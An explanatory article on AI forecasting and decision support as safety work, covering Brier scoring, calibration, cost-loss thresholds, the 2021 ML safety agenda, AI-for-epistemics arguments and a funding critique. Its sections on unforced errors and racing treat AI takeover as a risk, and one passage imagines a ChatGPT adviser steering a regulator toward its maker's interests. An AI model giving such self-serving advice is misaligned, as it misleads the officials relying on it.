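# AI Forecasting and Decision Support as Safety Work

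## Forecasts, scores and the chain from prediction to decision

AI forecasting uses artificial intelligence to estimate how likely future events are. Decision support is the broader practice of giving decision-makers such estimates, or options and considerations they had overlooked. A 2021 research agenda for machine learning safety proposed building both kinds of system, on the grounds that even reliable AI is dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions. Better forecasts are meant to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or loss of control over AI. Judging whether they would do so requires knowing what makes a forecast good, how to score it, and when a good score leads to a better decision. Meteorologists worked out most of the answers long before anyone tried forecasting with language models.

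### Judgmental forecasts

In September 2011 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked volunteers whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, about the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a shard of glass after the coast guard caught him working illegally in South Korean waters. The killing surprised everyone, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues recount in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014).

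That 20% is a judgmental forecast: a probability for a future event that nobody can compute from structured data alone. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can compute theirs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physical model of the atmosphere many times, and its probability of heavy rain is the share of runs in which heavy rain occurs. Fishing disputes have no equivalent equations, and there is not always a long record to use instead. Karger, Bastani and colleagues give an example in *ForecastBench* (2025), their running test of AI forecasters. There is no usable time series for whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years.

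Some philosophers, including Mill and Keynes, doubted that one can assign a probability to a unique event. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) present the reply that every event is unique under some description, so its probability depends on which class of past events one compares it with. Choosing that class is a large part of the judgement. One can also approach the dispute practically, by collecting many such probabilities and later checking how accurate they were.

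The AI systems discussed here are automated forecasters, which research a question and return a probability without human help. They are built on large language models and are much more like the tournament volunteer than the weather model, because they read the news and weigh what they find. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported on a recent contest that both people and AI systems entered. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and what Brent crude would cost.

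Forecasts should use numbers because vague wording is easily misread and makes a forecast impossible to score. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant something better, according to the account that Mellers and colleagues repeat in their 2019 chapter. Such confusion is common. In slides titled *How much better can we get*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock lists the numbers people have in mind when they use such phrases, and "a real possibility" ranges from 22% to 89%.

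### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions a forecaster answers. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by saying 50% to every question.

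Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures on yes-or-no questions. The tournament researchers used his scale, so all their scores below are halved to match.

On the China Sea question, the trained teams averaged 0.72, about what a person would get by holding at 15% throughout. Untrained volunteers working alone did slightly better, at 0.66. This doesn't show that training makes people worse, or even that 15% was a mistake, because events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. A single score is mostly luck, so it helps to know what score a forecaster should expect on average.

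Suppose the true chance of the event is p and the forecaster says q. With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), depends only on the event, so no forecaster can reduce it. It is largest, at 0.25, for a fair coin toss. The second term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true one, and is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%. Honest reporting is therefore the only best strategy, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) covers the general case. Many natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. For example, if the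 score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes 70% would do best by saying 100%.

The floor p(1 − p) also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Someone who always forecasts 1% for events that happen one time in a hundred will average about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Comparing people with each other or with machines is meaningful only if they all forecast the same questions on the same dates.

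### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In the tournament's first two years, calibration was good overall but poor for forecasts at the top of the scale. When volunteers declared something certain in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

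Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Brier's paper works through ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because they gave rain a high probability on some occasions and a low one on others, and were mostly right about which was which. Someone deciding whether to pour concrete on a given morning would have learned only the local climate average from the constant 30% forecast.

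A calibrated forecaster can still lack resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that will happen from events that will not. The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution. If we group forecasts by stated probability, the average score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus the variability of the events. A forecaster who always says 30% for events that happen 30% of the time has a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so the score of 0.21 comes entirely from variability (0.3 × 0.7).

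### Where superforecasters come from

The China Sea question was part of a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won by a wide margin each year and collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events in four years.

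The project ran experiments inside the contest. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning or none. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. After the first year the researchers put the top 2% of performers, 60 people, into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. Their lead grew in the second year, when it should have shrunk if their earlier success had been luck.

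| Second-year group | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last. Much of their advantage came from better resolution, though they were also better calibrated. When the researchers rounded superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points, accuracy fell, so even small differences, such as between 20% and 24%, carried some information.

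Accounts differ on how much further ahead superforecasters could see. The Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, reports that they could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Tetlock's slides compare 400 days for superforecaster teams with 150 for regular forecasters, a much smaller ratio. The gap also reflects more than one factor. The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, but they chose superforecasters for their past performance and then grouped them together. Superforecasters also worked harder, revising often enough to make 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The results show that some people, when selected and organised in this way, are reliably better forecasters, but not how much of their advantage comes from talent. This hardly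 matters for later comparisons with AI systems, because those need a human benchmark that is hard to beat.

### When a forecast is worth something

"Forecasts possess no intrinsic value," wrote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, in a line that Palmer and Richardson take as the motto of *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014). They acquire value by influencing what people do. The simplest model of how this happens has a single precaution and a single threat. Let the precaution cost C, and let it avert a loss L that would otherwise follow if the event occurred. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, where p is the probability of the event. Taking the precaution costs C for certain. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL exceeds C, or in other words when

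p > C/L.

A regional governor might face a cost of 10 million to evacuate a coastal city and 100 million if a hurricane strikes it unprepared. Her threshold for evacuating is therefore a 10% chance of a strike. Without a forecast, she knows only that storms of this sort strike the city 5% of the time, so she does not evacuate. A forecast that raises the probability to 8% may be excellent, but it is worth nothing to her because she still does not evacuate. One that raises it to 15% leads her to evacuate, which saves an expected 5 million (15% of 100 million, less the 10 million for the evacuation).

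A forecast therefore has value only where it can move someone across the threshold at which they would act differently. In his slides, Tetlock asks what it was worth in July 2015 to know that the chance of Greece leaving the euro was 20%, when others thought it was 40%. By this rule, the answer depends on the user's threshold. A bank that should hedge at anything over 30% would have saved the price of a hedge, while a bank with a threshold of 10% would have hedged either way.

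The rule also explains why the decision-maker needs a probability and not just a yes or no. Palmer and Richardson compared the European Centre's many-run forecasts of rain in the summer of 2014 with its single most detailed run. For users whose ratio of cost to loss was very low or very high, acting on the single run was worse than relying on the historical average. The probabilities were useful to a much wider range of users.

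Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier score and the cost-loss rule are closely related. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, only people whose thresholds lie between p and q choose wrongly as a result. Each of them loses a share of L equal to the distance between their threshold and p. Doubling the sum of these shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives (p − q)², the avoidable part of the Brier score. A good Brier score therefore means good decisions, on average, for an imaginary population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

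Anyone guarding against catastrophe is at one end of that range, because L is enormous and C/L is therefore tiny. A precaution that costs a two-hundredth of the loss is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%. Suppose the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. An official who relies on that forecast does nothing when she should have acted. Yet the Brier penalty for the error is only 0.000081, the same as for saying 50.9% about a coin toss. The logarithmic score, another proper score, gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) sets out. Its penalty for the 0.1% forecast is more than eighty times its penalty for the coin-toss forecast. Most published comparisons of forecasters use the Brier score, so they are weak evidence about skill with small probabilities.

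### Five links from forecast to less harm

The governor in the example had the right question in front of her, heard the answer, did the arithmetic and had an evacuation plan that worked. Outside textbooks each of these can fail. For forecasting to reduce harm, five things have to be true:

1. The forecast is accurate.
2. It answers a question that matters.
3. It reaches the person deciding.
4. It changes the decision.
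5. The changed decision reduces harm.

Scores such as the Brier score measure only the first link in the chain from prediction to decision. Murphy distinguished the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match events, from their value to users. In the abstract of his 1993 essay on what makes a good forecast, he warned that the relationship between the two is nonlinear and that value does not necessarily rise with quality when quality is measured narrowly.

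At the second link, researchers are drawn to less useful questions because they need ones that resolve soon and without dispute. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Questions about catastrophe tend to take longer to resolve and be harder to define, so a forecaster who is excellent at tournament questions may not have been tested on them.

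The Bay of Pigs is a failure at the third link, because the estimate that arrived differed from the one that had been made. The fourth link is how people respond to a number they have received and understood. The cost-loss rule prescribes what a user should do, but Roulston and Smith point out in *The boy who cried wolf* that users may not follow it. They add to the model a compliance rate, the probability that a warning leads to action. If officials act on half of the warnings they get, they lose half of the saving, however good the forecaster is.

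The links multiply. If each held seven times in ten, independently of the others, about one forecast in six would make it to the end, and a large improvement in accuracy alone would move that figure only a little. (The seven in ten is for illustration; nobody has measured all five.)

The last link requires a causal forecast, an estimate of how an action would change the outcome, other things being equal. The probability that a hurricane will strike is not enough to determine whether evacuation would save lives. The cost-loss rule assumes a causal forecast when it treats the precaution as averting L. *Predictability past predictability present*, a paper on weather and its economic uses, separates severe weather from high-impact weather for a related reason, because the value of a forecast depends partly on whether anyone can act on it. A health ministry could complete the first four links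 by hearing of a 15% chance of a pandemic, believing it, and stockpiling a drug, yet protect nobody because the drug turns out not to work.

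## The case for forecasting and advisory tools as safety work

The argument for counting forecasting as safety work is that bad decisions can cause a catastrophe even when the technology works as intended. Machine learning researchers made this argument in 2021 with nuclear crises in mind. In 2024 other writers applied it to AI development. They feared that companies and governments would underestimate the danger and so mishandle the technology.

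### The 2021 proposal

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out an agenda for machine learning (ML) researchers in four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and highly unusual events, so that a self-driving car obeys a tilted stop sign but ignores one printed on a shirt. Monitoring means spotting misuse and hidden behaviour, and making a system's stated confidence match how often it is right. Alignment means giving systems objectives that represent what people value, which is harder than rewarding something measurable such as clicks. Systemic safety covers hazards in the setting where people use the system.

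Robustness, monitoring and alignment all aim to improve the AI system itself. Systemic safety deals with cases where a good system still leads to harm. For example, a hacker might take over a well-behaved system through flaws in the ordinary software around it, so systemic safety includes cybersecurity. It also deals with poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

Hendrycks and colleagues use nuclear weapons to illustrate the effect of poor decisions. The weapons were dependable, but misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War still led to several close calls. Some alarms began with faulty warning equipment, so unreliable technology and poor judgement are harder to separate than the analogy suggests. Similarly, an AI system that does exactly what its operators want is dangerous if they are about to make a terrible mistake. Leaders make their most pivotal decisions in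 crises, and as armies turn ML into weapons, future crises may be just as risky as those of the Cold War.

The agenda proposes two kinds of tool for these situations, one of which is an automated forecaster. Leaders already rely on human forecasts of events over the next few months or years, and good forecasts require piecing together scattered, untidy information. ML systems might be able to use more of that information, work faster, consider several perspectives and avoid partisanship. Researchers could test how robust such a system is by having it predict pivotal historical events using only data from before they happened.

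That test would need to include crises that subsided as well as crises that escalated, because a system that always predicts disaster would score very well if every test case ended in one. Researchers would also need to make sure that the system did not learn the outcomes during training, which is difficult for events as famous as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The other tool is an advisory system, which raises questions and considerations that leaders have missed. A forecaster can refine the estimate of a danger that someone has already defined, but it won't reveal one that nobody asked about. For example, an official who sees troops massing on a border might want the probability of an invasion. An advisory system could point out that the same army exercises there every autumn, list similar build-ups and how they ended, and suggest asking what a third country would do. Hendrycks and colleagues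 hoped that such systems would eventually also propose options and set out trade-offs. They would then help leaders ask important questions and choose effective actions, which accurate forecasts alone cannot do.

The agenda also includes warnings that people may rely too much on a forecasting tool and that careless presentation of its results may encourage them to take risks. Even a perfectly accurate forecast can encourage risk-taking. Suppose a president will issue an ultimatum only if she thinks the chance of war is below 10%. She believes it is 20%, so she holds back. A better forecast then correctly puts the chance at 5%, and she goes ahead. She has made a better decision by her own standards, but the world now faces a 5% chance of war that it would otherwise have avoided.

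Hendrycks and colleagues call this part of their agenda "a speculative approach", and they report no experiment in which such a tool improved a decision. They acknowledge that technical solutions have limits and that safe use of AI will require policy work, but they focused on ML tools because they expected most of their readers to be ML researchers. Their argument therefore supports improving leaders' decisions in general, but doesn't show that an AI adviser would help a government more than extra analysts or a direct telephone line to a rival capital.

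### Poor judgement as a hazard

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a reply to the objection that helping politicians think more clearly is too remote from AI safety. It is a guide to analysing existential risk, which is the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. It draws on modern accident analysis, which treats accidents in complex systems as the product of many interacting causes. Weak safety culture or pressure to beat a competitor can make a disaster more likely without directly triggering it. The paper's list of such background factors includes "leadership epistemics", the awareness and prudence of leaders and the quality of an organisation's collective thinking. Researchers would neglect these factors if they had to link their work directly to a specific failure.

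This is a good reason not to dismiss the area, but it shows little about how much the area matters. Almost any improvement to education or government could be said to reduce risk in the same diffuse way. Hendrycks and Mazeika do describe some more specific routes. Better judgement could make conflict between states less likely, which would give them less reason to build AI weapons. Better judgement could also protect leaders from highly persuasive AI systems and help them use powerful technology prudently. The guide adds that advisory systems could catch inconsistencies in a leader's thinking, such as a minister's estimates of a 10% chance of war this year and a 15% chance of war this month.

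The guide gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of when such tools would matter most, because in such a crisis passions are high and leaders must decide quickly, perhaps on gut reaction. Nobody can develop and test a forecasting system during one. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should generally prepare for crises in advance, because what people do in an emergency depends on which ideas are already available.

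They also scored twelve research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much substantial progress on a problem would reduce risk, neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML for improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
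| ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the twelve problems received the top score for importance, but epistemics and cyberdefence did not. Even these supporters therefore thought that success in epistemics would reduce risk less than success in most other areas of safety. Much of its appeal came from its neglectedness score, which is out of date. By August 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus was running a series of contests only for bots, and the funder Open Philanthropy had paid the company FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests for AI.

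Another reason Hendrycks and Mazeika described the area as tentative is that the work is less useful for safety if researchers cannot build better forecasters without making AI more capable in general. The guide's checklist of warning signs includes progress in "general prediction".

### From advising leaders to AI for epistemics

The 2021 agenda describes AI as a tool that a leader might consult. Lukas Finnveden's essay for the research organisation Forethought, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), starts from a more radical possibility, that AI becomes able to do almost all the economically relevant work that people do. AI would then do most of the research and forecasting that society relies on, and much of the communication, whether or not anyone planned for this. "AI for epistemics" is the effort to make this change improve how people find out what is true and reason about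 decisions. Its goal is for the people or AI systems making important decisions to have unbiased beliefs informed by as much of the evidence as is practical.

Using AI for this work has some advantages over hiring more analysts. Copying software costs almost nothing. Researchers can also control what information a system has seen and repeat the same experiment to find out which ways of reasoning work best, which they can't do with human analysts, who can't forget what they already know. But Finnveden also warns that if AI systems make all the important decisions, people will have less incentive to keep their own beliefs accurate.

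He divides the work into two categories. The first is measuring AI systems' epistemic abilities and raising them, especially relative to the systems' other abilities. One example would be automatically generating many forecasting questions and later checking the answers. The second is getting people to trust AI findings to the right degree. He writes more about abilities, but says this is an accident of how the essay came about and that he does not consider trust less important.

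The researcher Carl Shulman illustrates the problem of trust in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose a regulator asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and gets a recommendation that favours OpenAI. The advice might be right, but the regulator would have no good way of knowing. Finnveden suggests several remedies. Independent evaluators could publish how often a system makes false statements and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. Organisations with different political loyalties could each check the same system, or train their own and see whether the answers agree. A non-partisan government agency could use AI to advise officials and review the AI advice used elsewhere in government.

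Finnveden thinks the most important users are the leading AI companies and governments, because they are likely to have the best systems when AI first becomes transformative and their decisions then will matter more than most. He therefore wants researchers to impress them with early demonstrations so that they invest in epistemic tools in time. He is unsure that this would work, since companies and governments may judge AI mainly by how clever it seems in general. He concedes that forecasting has not caught on widely among people, but he thinks AI forecasting should spread more easily because AI developers already measure performance with numbers and because AI's advantage over human experts will keep growing.

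Qureshi's article for 80,000 Hours, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, now also recommends this work as a career. It suggests that AI tools could greatly improve decisions and that people might be able to speed up their rollout relative to other AI.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden's main reason for caring about this is that most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, "comes from 'unforced errors'". The vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance that it will, and so accept dangers they would refuse if they understood them. If he learned that people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about this risk, he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of takeover. He says much the same about human extinction. Hardly any powerful people want it, and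 he strongly suspects that the rest could stop anyone who did.

The estimate is based on personal judgement rather than a model or dataset. It describes a world in which everyone important already has accurate beliefs, so it is an upper limit on what better tools could achieve. Suppose the probability of takeover is 20% and accurate beliefs would cut it to 10%. A tool that brought leaders a tenth of the way from their current beliefs to accurate ones might lower the probability to 19%, if the effect is proportional. A reduction of one percentage point would still be an enormous benefit from a piece of software, which is why supporters are not discouraged by a low chance of success.

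"Well-calibrated" also has to mean more here than in a forecasting tournament. Takeover would happen at most once, so nobody can check how often it happens when leaders give it a 20% chance. Even if someone could check, calibration without resolution would not be enough, because the argument requires leaders to know roughly how large the danger is and which AI systems to worry about.

It also assumes that accurate beliefs would make leaders more worried. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If the sceptics are right, better forecasting would mostly reassure leaders, and there would be little takeover risk to halve.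 If the concerned group is right, the benefit could be as large as Finnveden hopes, provided that the tools give the higher figure. The worst case is that the risk is high but leaders trust a forecaster that puts it near 0.1%, perhaps because its developers trained it to imitate superforecasters. Leaders would then be more confident in their mistake than if they had never consulted it.

### Why start early

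Supporters argue that working on forecasting now is worthwhile even if AI will eventually be excellent at almost everything, because the outcome is path-dependent, meaning that early choices affect where society ends up or how long it takes to get there. Shulman agrees that the technology for very good forecasting will come eventually, just as any advanced society will discover that germs cause disease.

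Some of Finnveden's reasons concern why bad epistemics can persist. People with poor methods of finding the truth are also poor at recognising better ones. Political and self-serving incentives already make people's beliefs less accurate than the available evidence allows, and those incentives will not disappear when AI improves. The time to win support for good methods may also be limited. A political party may welcome an impartial AI analyst while it expects the analyst to support its views, but it will be less enthusiastic once the analyst's reports contradict them.

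Other reasons concern timing and access. AI companies could work steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis, or they could use their best systems almost entirely for technical research and leave forecasting until later. Even a delay of a year or two could matter. Shulman thinks that once AI can automate its own improvement, having two years instead of two months for safety work could make an enormous difference. Getting excellent forecasts long before everyone else would give a company or government power over others. If governments, opposition parties and rival companies get these forecasts at about the same time, they can check one another.

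Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but weaker than his case that epistemics matters. The argument from delay is the most convincing because it assumes the least. It holds even if good forecasting would eventually arrive anyway, as long as the most important decisions come before it does. It can also be partly tested by watching whether AI companies build these tools without encouragement. If they do, outside work adds less, especially work that more powerful general systems would soon make obsolete.

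### The COVID-19 example

The same interview, published as *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), gives the most detailed account of how AI advice might prevent a catastrophe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work. Asked for a concrete case, Shulman went through the COVID-19 pandemic from beginning to end and described what trustworthy AI advisers might have changed.

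He starts before the outbreak. COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage, so he considers it worth spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent such a pandemic. A 1% annual chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion a year. Some of that money would have paid for surveillance that could identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials there may have had career reasons to play down bad news. An AI adviser would have given them cover for reporting it, and leaders in Beijing would have had a forecast of what an uncontrolled outbreak might do to the economy and the party's reputation.

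In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other organisations from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which was faulty and late. An adviser could have shown the president how much the delay was harming the response and his chances of re-election. Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed, the government programme that paid for vaccine production before trials had finished, should have spent at least ten times more. Advisers could also have pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner, and predicted which regulatory delays would get in the way.

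Public health researchers had long known, as Shulman says, that a severe pandemic was likely and that coronaviruses were a leading candidate. In much of his story, AI helps by being a source that people at every level would trust and that leaders could not easily ignore, rather than by supplying missing knowledge. If the public knows what an honest AI recommends, a politician can cite it to justify a controversial decision, and will look much worse for ignoring it. Trust therefore matters at least as much as accuracy. The story also depends on AI systems much more capable and widely trusted than any that existed during the pandemic, so it illustrates what people hope such tools could do but is not evidence that they would do it.

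Shulman does not assume that leaders are selfless, and the AI advisers in his story appeal to re-election and reputation. Their advice could still have helped the public because, in a pandemic, policies that served the leader's interests would often have served the public too. An incumbent president wanted a vaccine before the election, and so did people at risk of dying. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that the president's opponents could have asked their own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the vote. He also doubts that social questions are as answerable as scientific ones, or that people would trust an adviser just because it had a good record. On social questions, Shulman replies that some people already forecast them better than others. For instance, people who understood vaccine development in depth were more likely to see that it could go much faster than in the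 past.

### When leaders want different things

Wiblin's election example shows where the case is weakest. A forecast helps people get what they want, so it reduces catastrophic risk only if they want to avoid the catastrophe enough to take precautions. Under the rule that a precaution is worth taking when p > C/L, the answer depends on whose costs and losses are counted.

Suppose an AI company would lose $1 billion by delaying a product for safety checks that would prevent a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the company everything it has, say $10 billion, and would cost the world $1 trillion. Delaying is in the company's interest only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, but it is in the world's interest at anything above 0.1%. If an excellent forecaster puts the chance at 2%, the checks would save the world an expected $20 billion, yet the company would still have no selfish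 reason to carry them out. Skipping them would not be an unforced error, because its executives fully understand the risk.

A government could require the checks, but it would have to justify them to the people they burden. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this point about restrictions on openly released AI models, which would require people and companies that benefit from the models to give something up because of a speculative future danger. When a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than others, the essay argues, the government owes them an explanation and not just a probability. An advisory system that sets out its reasoning might help with this more than a forecaster that returns only a number, though the people who lose out may reject the reasoning too. The essay does not object to companies using such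 forecasts for their own decisions.

Finnveden recognises that some risk would remain even if everyone had accurate beliefs. His main worry is a race in which the participants care about beating each other almost as much as about avoiding AI takeover. He expects a government that took the risk seriously to stop companies within its borders from racing. He is less sure about races between countries, but fairly optimistic as long as everyone involved puts the chance of takeover at 20% or more.

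A simple model shows why 20% might not be enough. Suppose two states each value winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and an AI takeover at −100. If either state races, there is a 20% chance of takeover. If both race or both stop, each has an equal chance of coming out ahead, unless AI takes over first. These illustrative numbers give one of the states the following expected values.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
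|---|---|---|
| This state races | 20 | 60 |
| This state stops | −20 | 50 |

Both states know the true risk, and both would rather stop together (50 each) than both race (20 each). Yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They need a way to check and enforce an agreement. Better forecasting won't help them, because neither is mistaken about the risk.

Knowing the risk of takeover helps more when that risk is higher. Racing while the rival stops is worth 100 − 200p, where p is the chance of takeover. Once p exceeds 25%, this falls below 50, the value of both states stopping. At 30% it is only 40, so a state that expects its rival to stop will want to stop too. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, because stopping alone means losing without removing the danger. For both to stop, each government must therefore have an accurate forecast and be confident that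 the other has seen a similar one, believes it and will act on it, even though one of them may have built the system that produced the forecast.

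## The case against paying for forecasting

Supporters of forecasting mostly argue from what it could do, while critics say it has few identifiable results so far. Much of the charitable money for it has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. By that movement's standards, a forecasting grant has to do more good than the same money would do elsewhere.

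Marcus Abramovitch (2026) makes the fullest case against paying for forecasting in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He says he was the top-ranked forecaster on the site Manifold for about a year. He also made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. He would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, but he wants effective altruists to stop paying for it.

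### A tool in search of a problem

Abramovitch thinks forecasting's supporters work in the wrong order. They ask how forecasts could improve decisions, when they should pick a problem and then look for whatever solves it. A health ministry that keeps running out of vaccines, for example, may need a second supplier more than it needs forecasts. Abramovitch compares forecasting's supporters to blockchain enthusiasts, who believed in the technology first and looked for uses afterwards.

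The comparison is a little unfair, because decision-makers already forecast. A funder who awards a grant is guessing that the recipient will achieve something with it. But a more accurate forecast helps only if it is about something the decision depends on, and often it isn't. *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced that the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was making forecasting an official focus area. One reader replied that if you tell someone there is a 26% chance of Putin losing power within two years, the response will often be "so what?" People want to know what his fall would mean for Ukraine or for the risk of nuclear war. Answering that requires a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens.

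According to *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on why forecasting has disappointed its admirers, practice makes people better calibrated on the questions they already track but barely affects how they choose those questions. This is less of a problem for the advisory systems in the 2021 agenda, which are meant to suggest questions.

### What the money has bought

Abramovitch added up grants in the funder's spreadsheets and estimates that effective altruists have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. At least one entry was wrong. The Swift Centre, which helps organisations use forecasts, replied that it had never received the millions he attributed to it and earned most of its income from clients, and he accepted the correction.

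Publicly known grants account for at least $39 million or so of the total. About $23 million of that comes from the largest grants that readers listed under Tereick's announcement: $8 million for two platforms at a University of Maryland laboratory, $8.5 million for the platform Metaculus and $6.6 million for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful. Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, which has since closed, gave out another $15.9 million in 2025. The $39 million leaves out most grants from 2024, smaller grants and grants from other funders, so a total near $100 million is possible but unconfirmed.

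Another reader of Abramovitch's post estimated that forecasting receives perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future. That looks low beside the fund's $15.9 million, especially as the reader included projects that many people would not call forecasting, such as the AI-testing organisation METR. Tereick said in 2024 that forecasting had taken about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. A small share limits how much money is lost if the funding was a mistake, but it doesn't show that the money was well spent.

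Abramovitch lists what other donations have achieved: hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI legislation that has passed or nearly passed. But he finds almost no cases in which a forecast demonstrably improved a decision about something the donors care about. He also doesn't think forecasting simply needs more time to catch on. By his rough estimate, people already trade about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, but much of what the public learns from them is about basketball players and the price of bitcoin five minutes ahead.

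His list of successes is uneven, though. It includes a law that nearly passed, which has not yet protected anyone, and a reader noticed that it contains no advance in technical AI safety. People who work to prevent rare catastrophes can seldom show that they saved lives, because nobody sees a catastrophe that didn't happen. It is fairer to ask for evidence of an intermediate result, such as a changed decision, but forecasting has few public examples of that either.

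*Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?* (Gooen and Lifland, 2024) identifies the unclear boundaries of the term "forecasting" as one reason people disagree about its importance. Eli Lifland, himself a forecaster, had judged a narrow version, in which many people each spend a little time on a question, and found the platforms underwhelming for their cost. Habryka, another participant in the 2024 discussion, counted research on when advanced AI will arrive as forecasting. He guessed that this research had redirected more charitable money in recent years than any other. If he is right, forecasting has had influence, but whether the money moved to better uses depends on whether those forecasts were accurate. Abramovitch expects some of the most influential ones to prove far too aggressive.

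Some defenders appeal to hits-based giving, which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few large successes will justify the total spending. Abramovitch accepts that this could have justified the first grants. But the method works only if funders stop backing projects that don't succeed, and he thinks it is time to stop funding forecasting. A superforecaster at the funder Founders Pledge, who shares much of his scepticism, replied that it is too early to tell. In 2024, Tereick had written of looking back on the programme in five to ten years. Neither side has said what result would settle the question, or by what date.

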